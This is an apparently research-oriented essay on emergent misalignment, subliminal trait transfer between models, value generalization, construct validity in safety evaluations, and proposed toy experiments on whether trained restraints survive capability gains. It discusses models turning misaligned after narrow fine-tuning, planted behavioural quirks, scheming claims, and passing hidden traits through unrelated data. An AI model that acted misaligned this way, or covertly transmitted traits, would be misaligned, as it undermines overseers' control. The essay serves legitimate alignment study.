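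The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because the researchers reported only the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination. They also averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. But the relationship appeared in many layers, and a separate experiment supports it. The researchers rewrote training examples in another format without changing their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

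This suggests why a model trained on number lists shows the change only when a test prompt looks like the training prompts. A request to continue a list is probably far from an ordinary question in the model's activations. Li and colleagues didn't test number lists, so this explanation is an extrapolation.

The paper uses its results to argue against a popular explanation, in which narrow training brings out a general "evil persona" that the model already contains. If all such training strengthened one persona, the internal changes should be interchangeable, but they weren't. In a model trained on bad medical advice, subtracting the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Subtracting the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

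Their other argument is weaker because prompting didn't produce one clear pattern to compare with fine-tuning. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data averaged −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models.

Surface properties of the data can also mislead people about recovery from misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, mostly because of a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could push models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

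### An abrupt onset

The change can also arrive suddenly during fine-tuning, which makes it look like grokking. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues studied this with an especially small kind of fine-tuning called rank-1 LoRA. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two trained vectors:

W′ = W + b·aᵀ.

For an input x, the layer's output changes by (a·x)b. The input affects the size of the change, but the change always lies along b, so researchers can track how a single direction forms during training.

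In summarizing the result, *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that the models learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The transition appeared both in the trained weights and in how misbehavior responded to scaling. The summary also reports that Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient norm, the size of the training signal, peaked well before the behavior changed.

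Measuring the weights is useful because behavioral scores can make a gradual change look abrupt. An answer usually counts as misaligned if a judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100, so a slow decline past 30 would produce a jump in the share of misaligned answers, just as accuracy can jump when the loss falls smoothly. A sudden turn in b doesn't depend on that threshold.

These experiments still don't reproduce a sharp left turn on a small scale, because the abrupt change was in the model's conduct rather than its abilities. It could already write code and give advice before fine-tuning. Grokking does involve a leap in capability, but there is no value for that leap to disrupt.

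### A teacher's preferences in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning does not require numbers that already have well-known associations. One model, the teacher, has a trait, such as a fondness for owls. It generates lists of numbers unrelated to the trait, and a second model, the student, trains on them. Cloud and colleagues reported that the student could pick up the teacher's trait. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), researchers have since found such transfer with several kinds of training data, model families and traits, though they usually needed tens of thousands of examples.

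A short calculation shows why it helps if the teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose the student has the original weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where the small change Δ gives it the trait. On number prompts, their outputs differ by approximately JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

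Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly toward Δ whenever the trait has any effect on the numbers, even if no person could spot it. A student with different starting weights has a different J and a different gap to close, so this guarantee disappears.

The calculation requires no assumptions about language or preferences. It would apply equally to two addition networks with the same starting weights, one of which had learned to refuse some pairs. Transfer through unrelated numbers is therefore no evidence that the transferred property is a value.

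Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the effect more specifically in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behavior in some direction. Students trained on a steered teacher's number sequences learned the teacher's vector every time. Their activations shifted in the same direction as the teacher's, which the researchers checked against random vectors and vectors for other traits. A student's answers showed the trait only to the extent that the vector was good at producing it. Training on numbers can therefore change a model internally without the model showing any new preference when asked.

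The need for so much data also has a mathematical explanation. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, in which it must recover the teacher's vector from faint effects on the numbers. In a constructed example, a vector has two components, both equal to 1, and the first affects the numbers ten times as strongly as the second. Growth in the expected first training step is proportional to the square of that strength, so the first component grows 100 times as fast and the step points almost entirely along it.

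Random variation in the teacher's numbers adds an error to each component of the gradient. With n examples, the typical error is 10/√n in the first component and 1/√n in the second. By the end of training, the student has in effect divided these errors by 100 and 1, leaving 0.1/√n and 1/√n. The second, weaker component therefore needs 100 times as much data for the same precision. The paper reports that correcting for these unequal sensitivities substantially improved the direction that a student learned in a single step.

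In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute dropped subliminal learning from their experiments because they couldn't induce it reliably across models and datasets. They did induce emergent misalignment in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two methods that trained those models to agree with their own outputs then reduced the misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. Emergent misalignment can therefore be produced in many models, but it is often not very stable.

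### What a pretrained model brings to the numbers

Pretraining gives a language model associations between numbers, the people who use them and how those people behave. A narrow rule can select among these associations. In a constructed example, a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the speaker being hostile, and hostile speakers use numbers with bad reputations ten times as often as other people. By Bayes' rule, each such number multiplies the odds of a hostile speaker by ten. Three such numbers raise the odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, or a probability of about 91%. The numbers contain no instructions about how to treat people, so the change comes from associations the model already had.

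Fine-tuning isn't literally this calculation, and Li and colleagues' objections count against the version in which every narrow dataset selects the same hostile character. But their account also depends on what the model learned earlier, because they measure distance in the original model's activations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards, whether the activations came from the pretrained model or from the version already trained to follow instructions. These results don't show what the associations consist of, but they make it hard to attribute the wider behavior to the new rule alone.

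An addition network trained from scratch starts with no such associations. Mohamadi and colleagues proved a symmetry which implies that swapping 66 with 67 throughout its training data changes only the names. Swapping 666 with 667 throughout a pretrained language model's fine-tuning data could make a large difference, because the model has already learned different associations for the two numbers. As a control, an experimenter could fine-tune one copy of a model on lists of numbers with bad associations and another on the same lists with the numbers randomly renamed throughout. If only the first copy misbehaves elsewhere, the numbers' associations matter, not just the pattern they form.

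Subliminal learning relies on pretraining in another way. The student doesn't need to associate a particular number with owls, but its weights must allow a small shared change to alter what it says about owls. Two addition networks could pass on a refusal rule, but not a fondness for owls, because neither can express one.

### Values and surface features in a user's choices

A change in behavior on other subjects still needn't be a change in values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models generalize a person's choices by the value behind them or by a surface feature that accompanies it. In one example, a user repeatedly prefers an AI assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language, so the value and the style predict the choices equally well. The model must then predict whether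 the user would choose a harm-avoiding informal assistant or a justice-promoting formal one.

The researchers drew six of their values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They combined these with 20 surface preferences in eight areas, such as healthcare and law. They gave each of nine models 5, 20 or 40 of a user's choices and then one test question. On average, 30% of answers followed the value, and the share was significantly below 50% for every model.

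The number of examples made almost no difference, as one should expect. If value and style always occur together, 40 examples distinguish them no better than five. The test question therefore shows which explanation a model favors before it has any evidence to separate them. These models leaned toward style, with odds of 70 to 30.

| Condition | Share of answers that followed the value |
|---|---|
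| Standard question | 0.30 |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | 0.25 |
| Explicit instruction to go by the value | 0.33 |
| Standard question, where the user favored tradition | 0.51 |

Larger models did no better, and within model families the smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores, perhaps because the models often mentioned the surface features as they reasoned.

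Participants who knew which value a user held picked the matching option in 91% of 200 trials, which supports the materials. This isn't a human score on the benchmark, because the models had to work out the value for themselves. The models also did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options represented, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring the value from a pattern of choices.

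The benchmark also measures a model's predictions about someone else, so a model could wrongly guess that a user cares most about formal language and still avoid harm in its own actions. The researchers acknowledge that the value-based answer isn't always the reasonable one, and that real preferences are rarely so perfectly correlated with style. They gave the models examples in the prompt without changing the weights, so the results don't show what models would learn from fine-tuning on the same choices.

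The two-group version of combination refusal has the same design, but both of its candidate rules are about which symbols belong together, and neither rule is the reason for the other.

### Training one value and testing the rest

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, did change the weights. Their definition of values comes from the psychologist Milton Rokeach and also gives conflict a central place. To make the definition measurable, they treat each value as a function that picks one of two possible actions in a situation d. Values v₁ and v₂ conflict in d only if they pick different actions.

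Their 66 values came from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They trained separate copies of four base models on each of 49 values, using two training methods. They then tested every copy on conflicts involving all 66, with 11,188 situations in total. If a model's score for a value rises from a to a′, the effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a),

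and if the score falls, the divisor is a instead. Suppose a model sides with honesty in 60% of conflicts, and training it on some other value raises this to 80%. Then G = 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. If the training lowers the figure to 30%, G = −0.30/0.60 = −0.5.

A similar calculation on the addition table would be uninformative. An experimenter could train a network to refuse pairs from one set of 36 symbols, then test whether it refuses pairs from a second set that shares no symbols with the first. The training data give ordinary sums for pairs from the second set, so the network should refuse almost none of them, and G should be about zero. Values in a language model, by contrast, affect one another even when the training data for one don't cover the others.

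The researchers tried to predict these effects. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. They did much better by comparing the model's activations as it processed responses that supported or opposed each value, and the best such method reached 0.45. No symmetric measure could have done better than about 0.89, because training on one value may affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

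A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. The result shows that what a model does with a value matters more for its generalization than how people define the value, but not that the model holds the value as its own. A model with a broad habit of responding in an approved way could also score well, because the tests consist of generated situations and a language model judges the answers.

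Liu and colleagues tested whether trained values withstand pressure. They trained 64 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted into the conversation a message that went against those values, followed it with a generic user reply, and checked whether the model returned to its trained behavior. Copies trained on values with similar activations recovered more often (correlation 0.43), while similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't significantly predict recovery. This comes closer to testing a value than counting obedient answers does, but a single inserted message is mild pressure compared with a task where breaking the value would earn the model more reward.

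## What a result supports, and how to build a test closer to a goal

Researchers who study values in language models infer them from scores. An experimenter who counts how often an addition network refuses and draws a conclusion about goals is making the same kind of inference, but the conclusion is further from the evidence. Psychologists have worked out how to judge such inferences because they also try to measure things they can't observe directly.

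### From a score to a claim

A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that a test is supposed to reflect but that has no direct measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain it with an imaginary test. Students' scores correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to use the test to predict sweaty palms, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety requires ruling out other explanations for the scores, such as academic ambition. Evidence for the anxiety interpretation would include correlations with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly painful shocks disrupt thinking (0.55), but almost no correlation with career aims.

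A construct gets its meaning from a network of such expected relationships, so one score can support some conclusions and not others. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Compliance on held-out pairs is an excellent measure of how often a neural network refuses, but it may be a poor measure of restraint.

AI researchers have begun to apply this idea to their own tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that people care about math scores because they want to know whether a model could file their taxes or price their insurance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls safety benchmarks a proxy of a proxy, because their designers turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then the answers into a number. A "refuse" token in an addition table is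 one step further from safety, because the prompts aren't about anything harmful.

Measures of the same construct should agree with each other and differ from measures of other constructs. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. It also cites an earlier finding that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does, so these benchmarks may partly measure capability. Answer refusal has this problem in an extreme form, because a network has to learn addition before it can refuse unseen pairs. Combination refusal, where the network refuses if both operands belong to a set of 36, avoids the problem. But a measure of restraint should also differ from a measure of how often a network prints stars, and the symmetry between the two tasks makes that impossible.

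Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case, in which many studies had measured empathy by how well a judge could predict another person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended on attributes of the judge that affected how the judge saw anybody, so the scores weren't evidence that the judge had understood a particular person. Mathematical analysis can therefore rule out an interpretation before anyone collects more data.

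Coaching offers another way to check a test of intellectual functioning. The test can still be a good measure if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their score, and is a poor one if only the score improves. Training a network on forbidden pairs is like coaching, but an addition table has no equivalent of schoolwork where a more general restraint could show.

### What each outcome shows

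The experimenter can observe four main outcomes when a network learns to add under a refusal rule.

| Outcome on held-out forbidden pairs | What it shows about this network | What it suggests about learning order if most seeds agree |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept: refusals stay near 100% while other sums become correct | Learning to add didn't displace the rule | The rule has enough support at this data size and weight decay |
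| Rule learned late: correct sums come first and refusals later | For a time, it could add but didn't yet apply the rule | Addition is easier to learn than the rule or has more examples |
| Rule lost, with wrong numbers in place of refusals | It gives neither the refusal nor the sum | The two tasks may interfere, or the network may be deteriorating generally |
| Rule lost through competent violation: correct sums replace refusals | It now applies addition where it used to refuse | The general method for addition spreads to pairs where the rule has too little support |

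A network that has not yet learned the rule and one that learned it and then lost it can look identical at a single checkpoint, because both give correct sums on forbidden pairs. Only earlier checkpoints can show whether the network had learned the rule. Claims about learning order also need many runs and proper statistics, which are often missing in AI research. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers in one review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

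Claims about trained refusals in language models, or about goals, need evidence that even a dramatic competent violation in an addition network does not provide. For a claim about refusals, researchers would have to find the same pattern when a language model gains an ability, and check whether a harmless trained habit, such as answering gardening questions in French, changes in the same way. A claim about goals needs a system that can reach or avoid an outcome by several routes. For the sharp left turn, researchers would also have to show that a leap in capability caused the goal to fail, and that the new capability reached far beyond the training environment.

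It is also hard to interpret a prediction that fails. Suppose an experimenter predicts that refusals will collapse at the transition, but they stay at 100%. Cronbach and Meehl's analysis allows three readings:

- Compliance doesn't measure the kind of alignment that the hypothesis is about.
- The hypothesis is wrong.
- The experiment didn't test it properly, for instance because training enforced the rule throughout.

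The experimenter should write down in advance what each outcome would count against, because otherwise a supporter and a skeptic could each choose the reading that suits them. Anyone who changes the theory to fit the result needs fresh data to test the new version. Varied predictions also test a theory better than similar ones. Ten forbidden sets in the same addition table test almost the same prediction ten times, while an addition table, a maze and a language model would test it in three quite different settings.

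### Choosing words for the result

The wording of a report can make a result sound stronger than it is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which became famous as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Researchers had also failed to rule out the more mundane explanation that the animals signed almost at random until they got what they wanted.

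Writing that "the network abandoned its restraint once it became capable" would be a similar overinterpretation. A better report, with invented numbers, would be "Refusals on held-out forbidden pairs fell from 98% to 3% between epochs 9,000 and 11,000, while correct sums on those pairs rose from 1% to 96%."

Summerfield and colleagues suggest changing a test's cover story to see how much of the alarm depends on it. For example, one model might waver between finishing its task and obeying an instruction to shut down. Another might be told to recommend one dessert, learn that a different one is better, and waver between the two. They regard the cases as formally equivalent, but only the first sounds like a threat to humanity. The star rule changes the cover story for refusals in the same way.

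They accept that researchers will use mental terms, but ask for evidence that fits each term. Calling something deception, for example, requires evidence that the system represents the facts accurately while it misleads someone. A claim that an addition network withholds a sum should meet a similar standard, and should use separate words for capability and propensity (a tendency to act a certain way). If the correct sum scores highest when the experimenter blocks the "refuse" output, the network has the capability to produce it. If the sum appears on a forbidden pair without any such intervention, the network also has a propensity to produce it.

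Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They reply that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how people assess the evidence, and that unreliable claims would damage the whole field's credibility. Their reply seems right, and people can still take precautions before the evidence is conclusive.

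### Is the network a good specimen?

A model organism is a language model that researchers train to show some behavior so that they can study it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three criteria for a good one. The criteria are meant for testing interpretability tools on language models, but all three are useful for checking an addition network.

**The behavior is present and specific.** Wang and colleagues trained a medical model to favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They measured how often it chose that diagnosis with and without the triggering feature. For combination refusal, the experimenter can replace one operand of a forbidden pair with a number outside the set. A network that has learned the rule should then stop refusing.

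**General capability survives.** Wang and colleagues compare two models that each showed a planted quirk in about 71% of tests, but one had also begun to repeat itself in ordinary conversation. They therefore compare each organism with the model it came from. An addition network starts from random weights and has no earlier model to compare with, so the best comparison is a run with the same seed and no refusal rule.

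**The outputs look natural.** The model's reasoning and activations shouldn't show obvious traces of the special training. In an addition network, the experimenter can check whether the rule changes the network's method of adding angles or the number of frequencies it uses.

These checks can affect conclusions about a network's internals. In one set of 19 organisms, a simple tool for reading activations recovered the planted quirk better when the organism kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and that someone could tune a model to score well on the criteria without making it more realistic.

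The harder problem for an addition network is deciding what would make it realistic. A language model with a planted bias resembles the language models people use, but an addition network with a refusal rule could pass all three checks and still be a good example only of small networks that add.

### Why a small network might still count

A finding about which learned behaviors survive training might also apply to an AI's goals, because goals would also have to be stored in the weights and would be shaped by the same kind of training, with the same bias toward solutions that are simple or need only small weights. This is a good reason to study output rules, but it would support a claim about goals only if training affected goals and output rules in the same way. It might not, because goals may be connected to planning and to knowledge of the world, while an isolated rule is not.

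In Cronbach and Meehl's account of temperature, people first judged heat by touch. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of heat, but people accepted it as one because its expansion matched what they felt and then revealed more regular relationships than touch could. An output rule might similarly be a crude beginning. But people could compare mercury with touch from the start, while nobody has yet shown that the survival of an output rule matches the survival of anything more clearly a goal.

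Another argument is that a single clear counterexample can refute a universal claim. If someone claimed that a sudden gain in capability always destroys any trained behavior that the main task doesn't support, one well-run experiment in which an addition network kept such a behavior would refute it. Yudkowsky comes fairly close to such a general claim. In a passage quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment under optimization processes such as natural selection and gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

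However, he limits the claim to capabilities that have begun to generalize far, and Soares says that alignment fails "by default", without technical solutions. Completing the rest of an addition table isn't far generalization, so neither would have to give up his position. Soares does say that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and that he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. An addition network can't pass those thresholds, and an explanation of why it keeps a rule would at most add a little to that technical understanding.

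### The missing asymmetry

The best objection to the stand-in starts from Soares's argument that something keeps pulling a system toward capability, with no similar pull toward the right objective. If the experimenter keeps the forbidden pairs in the training data, every missed refusal raises the loss, just as a wrong sum does. Training then pulls the model toward the rule in the same way as toward correct sums, so the rule's survival would be unsurprising.

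The experimenter could create an asymmetry by removing the forbidden pairs once the network has learned to refuse them, so that it keeps training on addition but no longer on refusal. But the refusal rule might disappear through ordinary forgetting, whether or not the network learns to add. Varma and colleagues describe ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as it trains on something else.

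A hypothetical experiment can separate forgetting from the effect of learning to add. The experimenter trains one group of networks on true sums and another on the same pairs with the answers shuffled, which the networks can memorize but can't generalize from. Both groups also learn combination refusal, which doesn't require addition. Once the networks reliably refuse unseen forbidden pairs, but before the first group learns to add, the experimenter removes the refusals from half the runs in each group. All the runs then continue for the same number of steps. The table gives invented values for compliance at the end.

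| | Refusals stay in training | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| True sums, so the network learns to add | 98% | 20% |
| Shuffled sums, so it only memorizes | 98% | 60% |

Removing the refusals lowers compliance by 78 points in the networks that learn to add and by 38 points in those that don't. The 40-point difference is an estimate of what learning to add contributes beyond forgetting. If the bottom-right figure were 22%, the difference would be 2 points, and forgetting would explain nearly all of the 78-point drop.

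Shuffled answers aren't a perfect comparison because memorizing them takes larger weights, which might themselves make the network lose the rule. A third group could train on about 1,000 true sums, too few for the network to generalize. The runs also have to be long enough, because a rule may disappear more slowly under weaker weight decay and so look more robust in a short run.

Even a real difference between the groups might have nothing to do with restraint. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) used five methods to make image classifiers forget pictures from two of ten classes. Networks that had grokked generally forgot them with less damage to the rest than networks from before grokking. Although the forgetting was deliberate, the result suggests that a network may store different things more separately after grokking. That would make any one of them easier to lose, and a matched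 star rule would be lost just as easily.

The comparison also leaves out the pressure that a capable system's own objectives put on restraints, and the changes such a system makes to the world. The addition table stays the same however well a network learns to add. By contrast, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* imagines a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago and returns to find contraception, ice cream and video games, choices that human abilities created and the designer never planned for.

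### A walk with a state to avoid

A test closer to a goal needs outputs that bring about an outcome. Here is a made-up example that no one appears to have run. An agent moves among the 113 residues by adding or subtracting either 1 or 10. It starts at 0 and has to reach 30, and it should avoid 20. The shortest route takes three moves and passes through 10 and 20. The shortest route that avoids 20 takes five moves, for example through 1, 11, 21 and 31.

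The agent learns by reinforcement learning on many combinations of start and target. At each step it receives its position, the target and the price of a move, k, which varies between 0.01 and 0.12 from one episode to the next. If it reaches the target in n moves and enters 20 v times, its total reward is

1 − k·n − 0.1·v.

With a penalty of k = 0.02 per move, the short route from 0 to 30 scores 1 − 0.06 − 0.10 = 0.84 and the detour scores 0.90. At k = 0.08, the short route scores 0.66 and the detour scores 0.60. The detour takes two extra moves but avoids the 0.10 deduction, so it scores higher only when 2k is less than 0.10, which means k is below 0.05.

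Away from 20, the best moves depend only on the target minus the current position, modulo 113. This subtraction table is the addition table with one set of symbols renamed. There are 12,544 combinations of start and target that don't end at 20. The experimenter can hold out some of them and measure capability as the share of held-out trips that the agent completes in the fewest moves. It isn't known whether capability would rise suddenly under this kind of training, so anyone studying a sudden transition would first have to look for settings that produce one.

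On only 50 of the trips, every shortest route goes through 20. The agent enters 20 by a move of 10 on 30 of these trips and by a move of 1 on the rest. The experimenter trains avoidance only on the first 30, which should appear in training more often than they would by chance so that the agent gets enough practice. To keep the rest for testing, the experimenter discards every training episode in which the agent enters 20 by a move of 1 or reaches a point from which the remaining trip is one of the test trips.

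Two explanations now fit the training data. The agent may have learned a habit about particular moves, such as "don't add 10 at 10", or it may treat being at 20 as bad. The shortest route from 21 to 19 subtracts 1 twice and passes through 20. The shortest detour takes four moves, through 11, 10 and 9. An agent with only the habit should go through 20, while an agent that treats being at 20 as bad should take the detour when it loses little by doing so.

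The experimenter gives the network a second output that predicts where each move leads, to distinguish failures of ability from failures of aim. If it predicts that subtracting 1 from 21 gives 20, and the agent still makes that move when k = 0.02, the agent's avoidance hasn't generalized even though it has the relevant information. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may have failed because it couldn't work out where the move leads.

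The test also needs a control state, because discarding episodes could itself discourage some routes. The experimenter can discard the corresponding episodes around state 70 without penalizing entry to it. If the agent also takes a detour from 71 to 69, it isn't responding to the penalty.

### Changing the cost and the moves

On all 30 training trips, the detour takes two extra moves, so an agent could learn to avoid 20 whenever k is below 0.05. Eight of the test trips can distinguish this rule from comparing the total rewards of the two routes. From 18 to 23, for example, the short route is five moves of 1. The detour adds 10 to reach 28 and then steps down to 23, which takes only one extra move. At k = 0.08, the route through 20 earns 0.50 and the detour earns 0.52. During training, entering 20 was always the better choice at that value of k, but here an agent that compares the rewards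 should avoid it.

The experimenter can also change what a move does. In an extended version, the large step is 7, 9, 10 or 12 during training, and the agent receives its size as another input. Eight combinations of position and large step then lead to 20, instead of the two that a fixed step of 10 gives, which the network could easily memorize. The experimenter then tests the agent with a large step of 8.

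| Test | Short route | Detour | Habit about particular moves | Cost attached to state 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by a move of 1, k = 0.02 | 21, 20, 19 | 21, 11, 10, 9, 19 | Goes through 20 | Takes the detour |
| Cheaper detour, k = 0.08 | 18 to 23 by ones | 18, 28, then down to 23 | Goes through 20 | Takes the detour |
| Large step of 8 into 20, k = 0.02 | 4, 12, 20, 28 | 4, 5, 13, 21, 29, 28 | Goes through 20 | Takes the detour |
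| Large step of 8 that misses 20, k = 0.02 | 2, 10, 18, 26 | Unnecessary | May avoid the large step at 10 | Takes the short route |

The last test detects an agent that has become cautious near 20 in general. It also shows whether the agent can use the new step size when nothing is at stake. If it can't, we can infer little about its aim from its behavior in the third test.

The walk also provides some of the pressure that the addition table lacks. An agent that wanders at random has no particular reason to enter 20. One that has learned to navigate can save two moves by going through it, so the reward that improves its navigation also gives it a reason to take the shortcut. The experimenter could stop penalizing entry into 20 partway through training and measure how quickly agents of different ability start to use it. This is closer to Soares's concern, although an agent that takes the shortcut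 after the penalty ends is doing what its current reward favors.

### What passing would mean

An agent that passed all these tests would have something that counts as a goal under several accounts of what a goal is. It would competently avoid an outcome in situations where training hadn't taught it to, and adjust when the effects of its moves changed. A single measure of how strongly it avoids the outcome would predict its choices across detours of different lengths. It would also have learned from the consequences of its moves, which Butlin requires and an addition table can't provide.

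The tests wouldn't show that the network contains an explicit objective that guides a search. Researchers would have to look inside the network to show that. If they found an internal marker for the state to avoid and changed it from 20 to 47, the agent should start taking detours around 47. Kenton and colleagues might still deny that the trained agent is an agent in their sense, because its weights no longer change and it adapts only to changes that its inputs describe.

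Failure would be less informative. Most networks might learn the habit because training included few ways of entering 20, and would learn to avoid the state if training included more. The experimenter would need to vary the number of step sizes before concluding that networks of this kind can't acquire the more general aim.

Passing would show very little about values. The agent would have one thing to avoid and one penalty to weigh it against, whereas a value should guide action in many kinds of situations, including when it conflicts with other standards. The only reason to avoid 20 is the 0.1 penalty, and the agent has no information about why the experimenter imposed it. If the experimenter had instead rewarded the agent with 0.1 for its first visit to 20, the same training might have produced an agent that went out of its way to get there.
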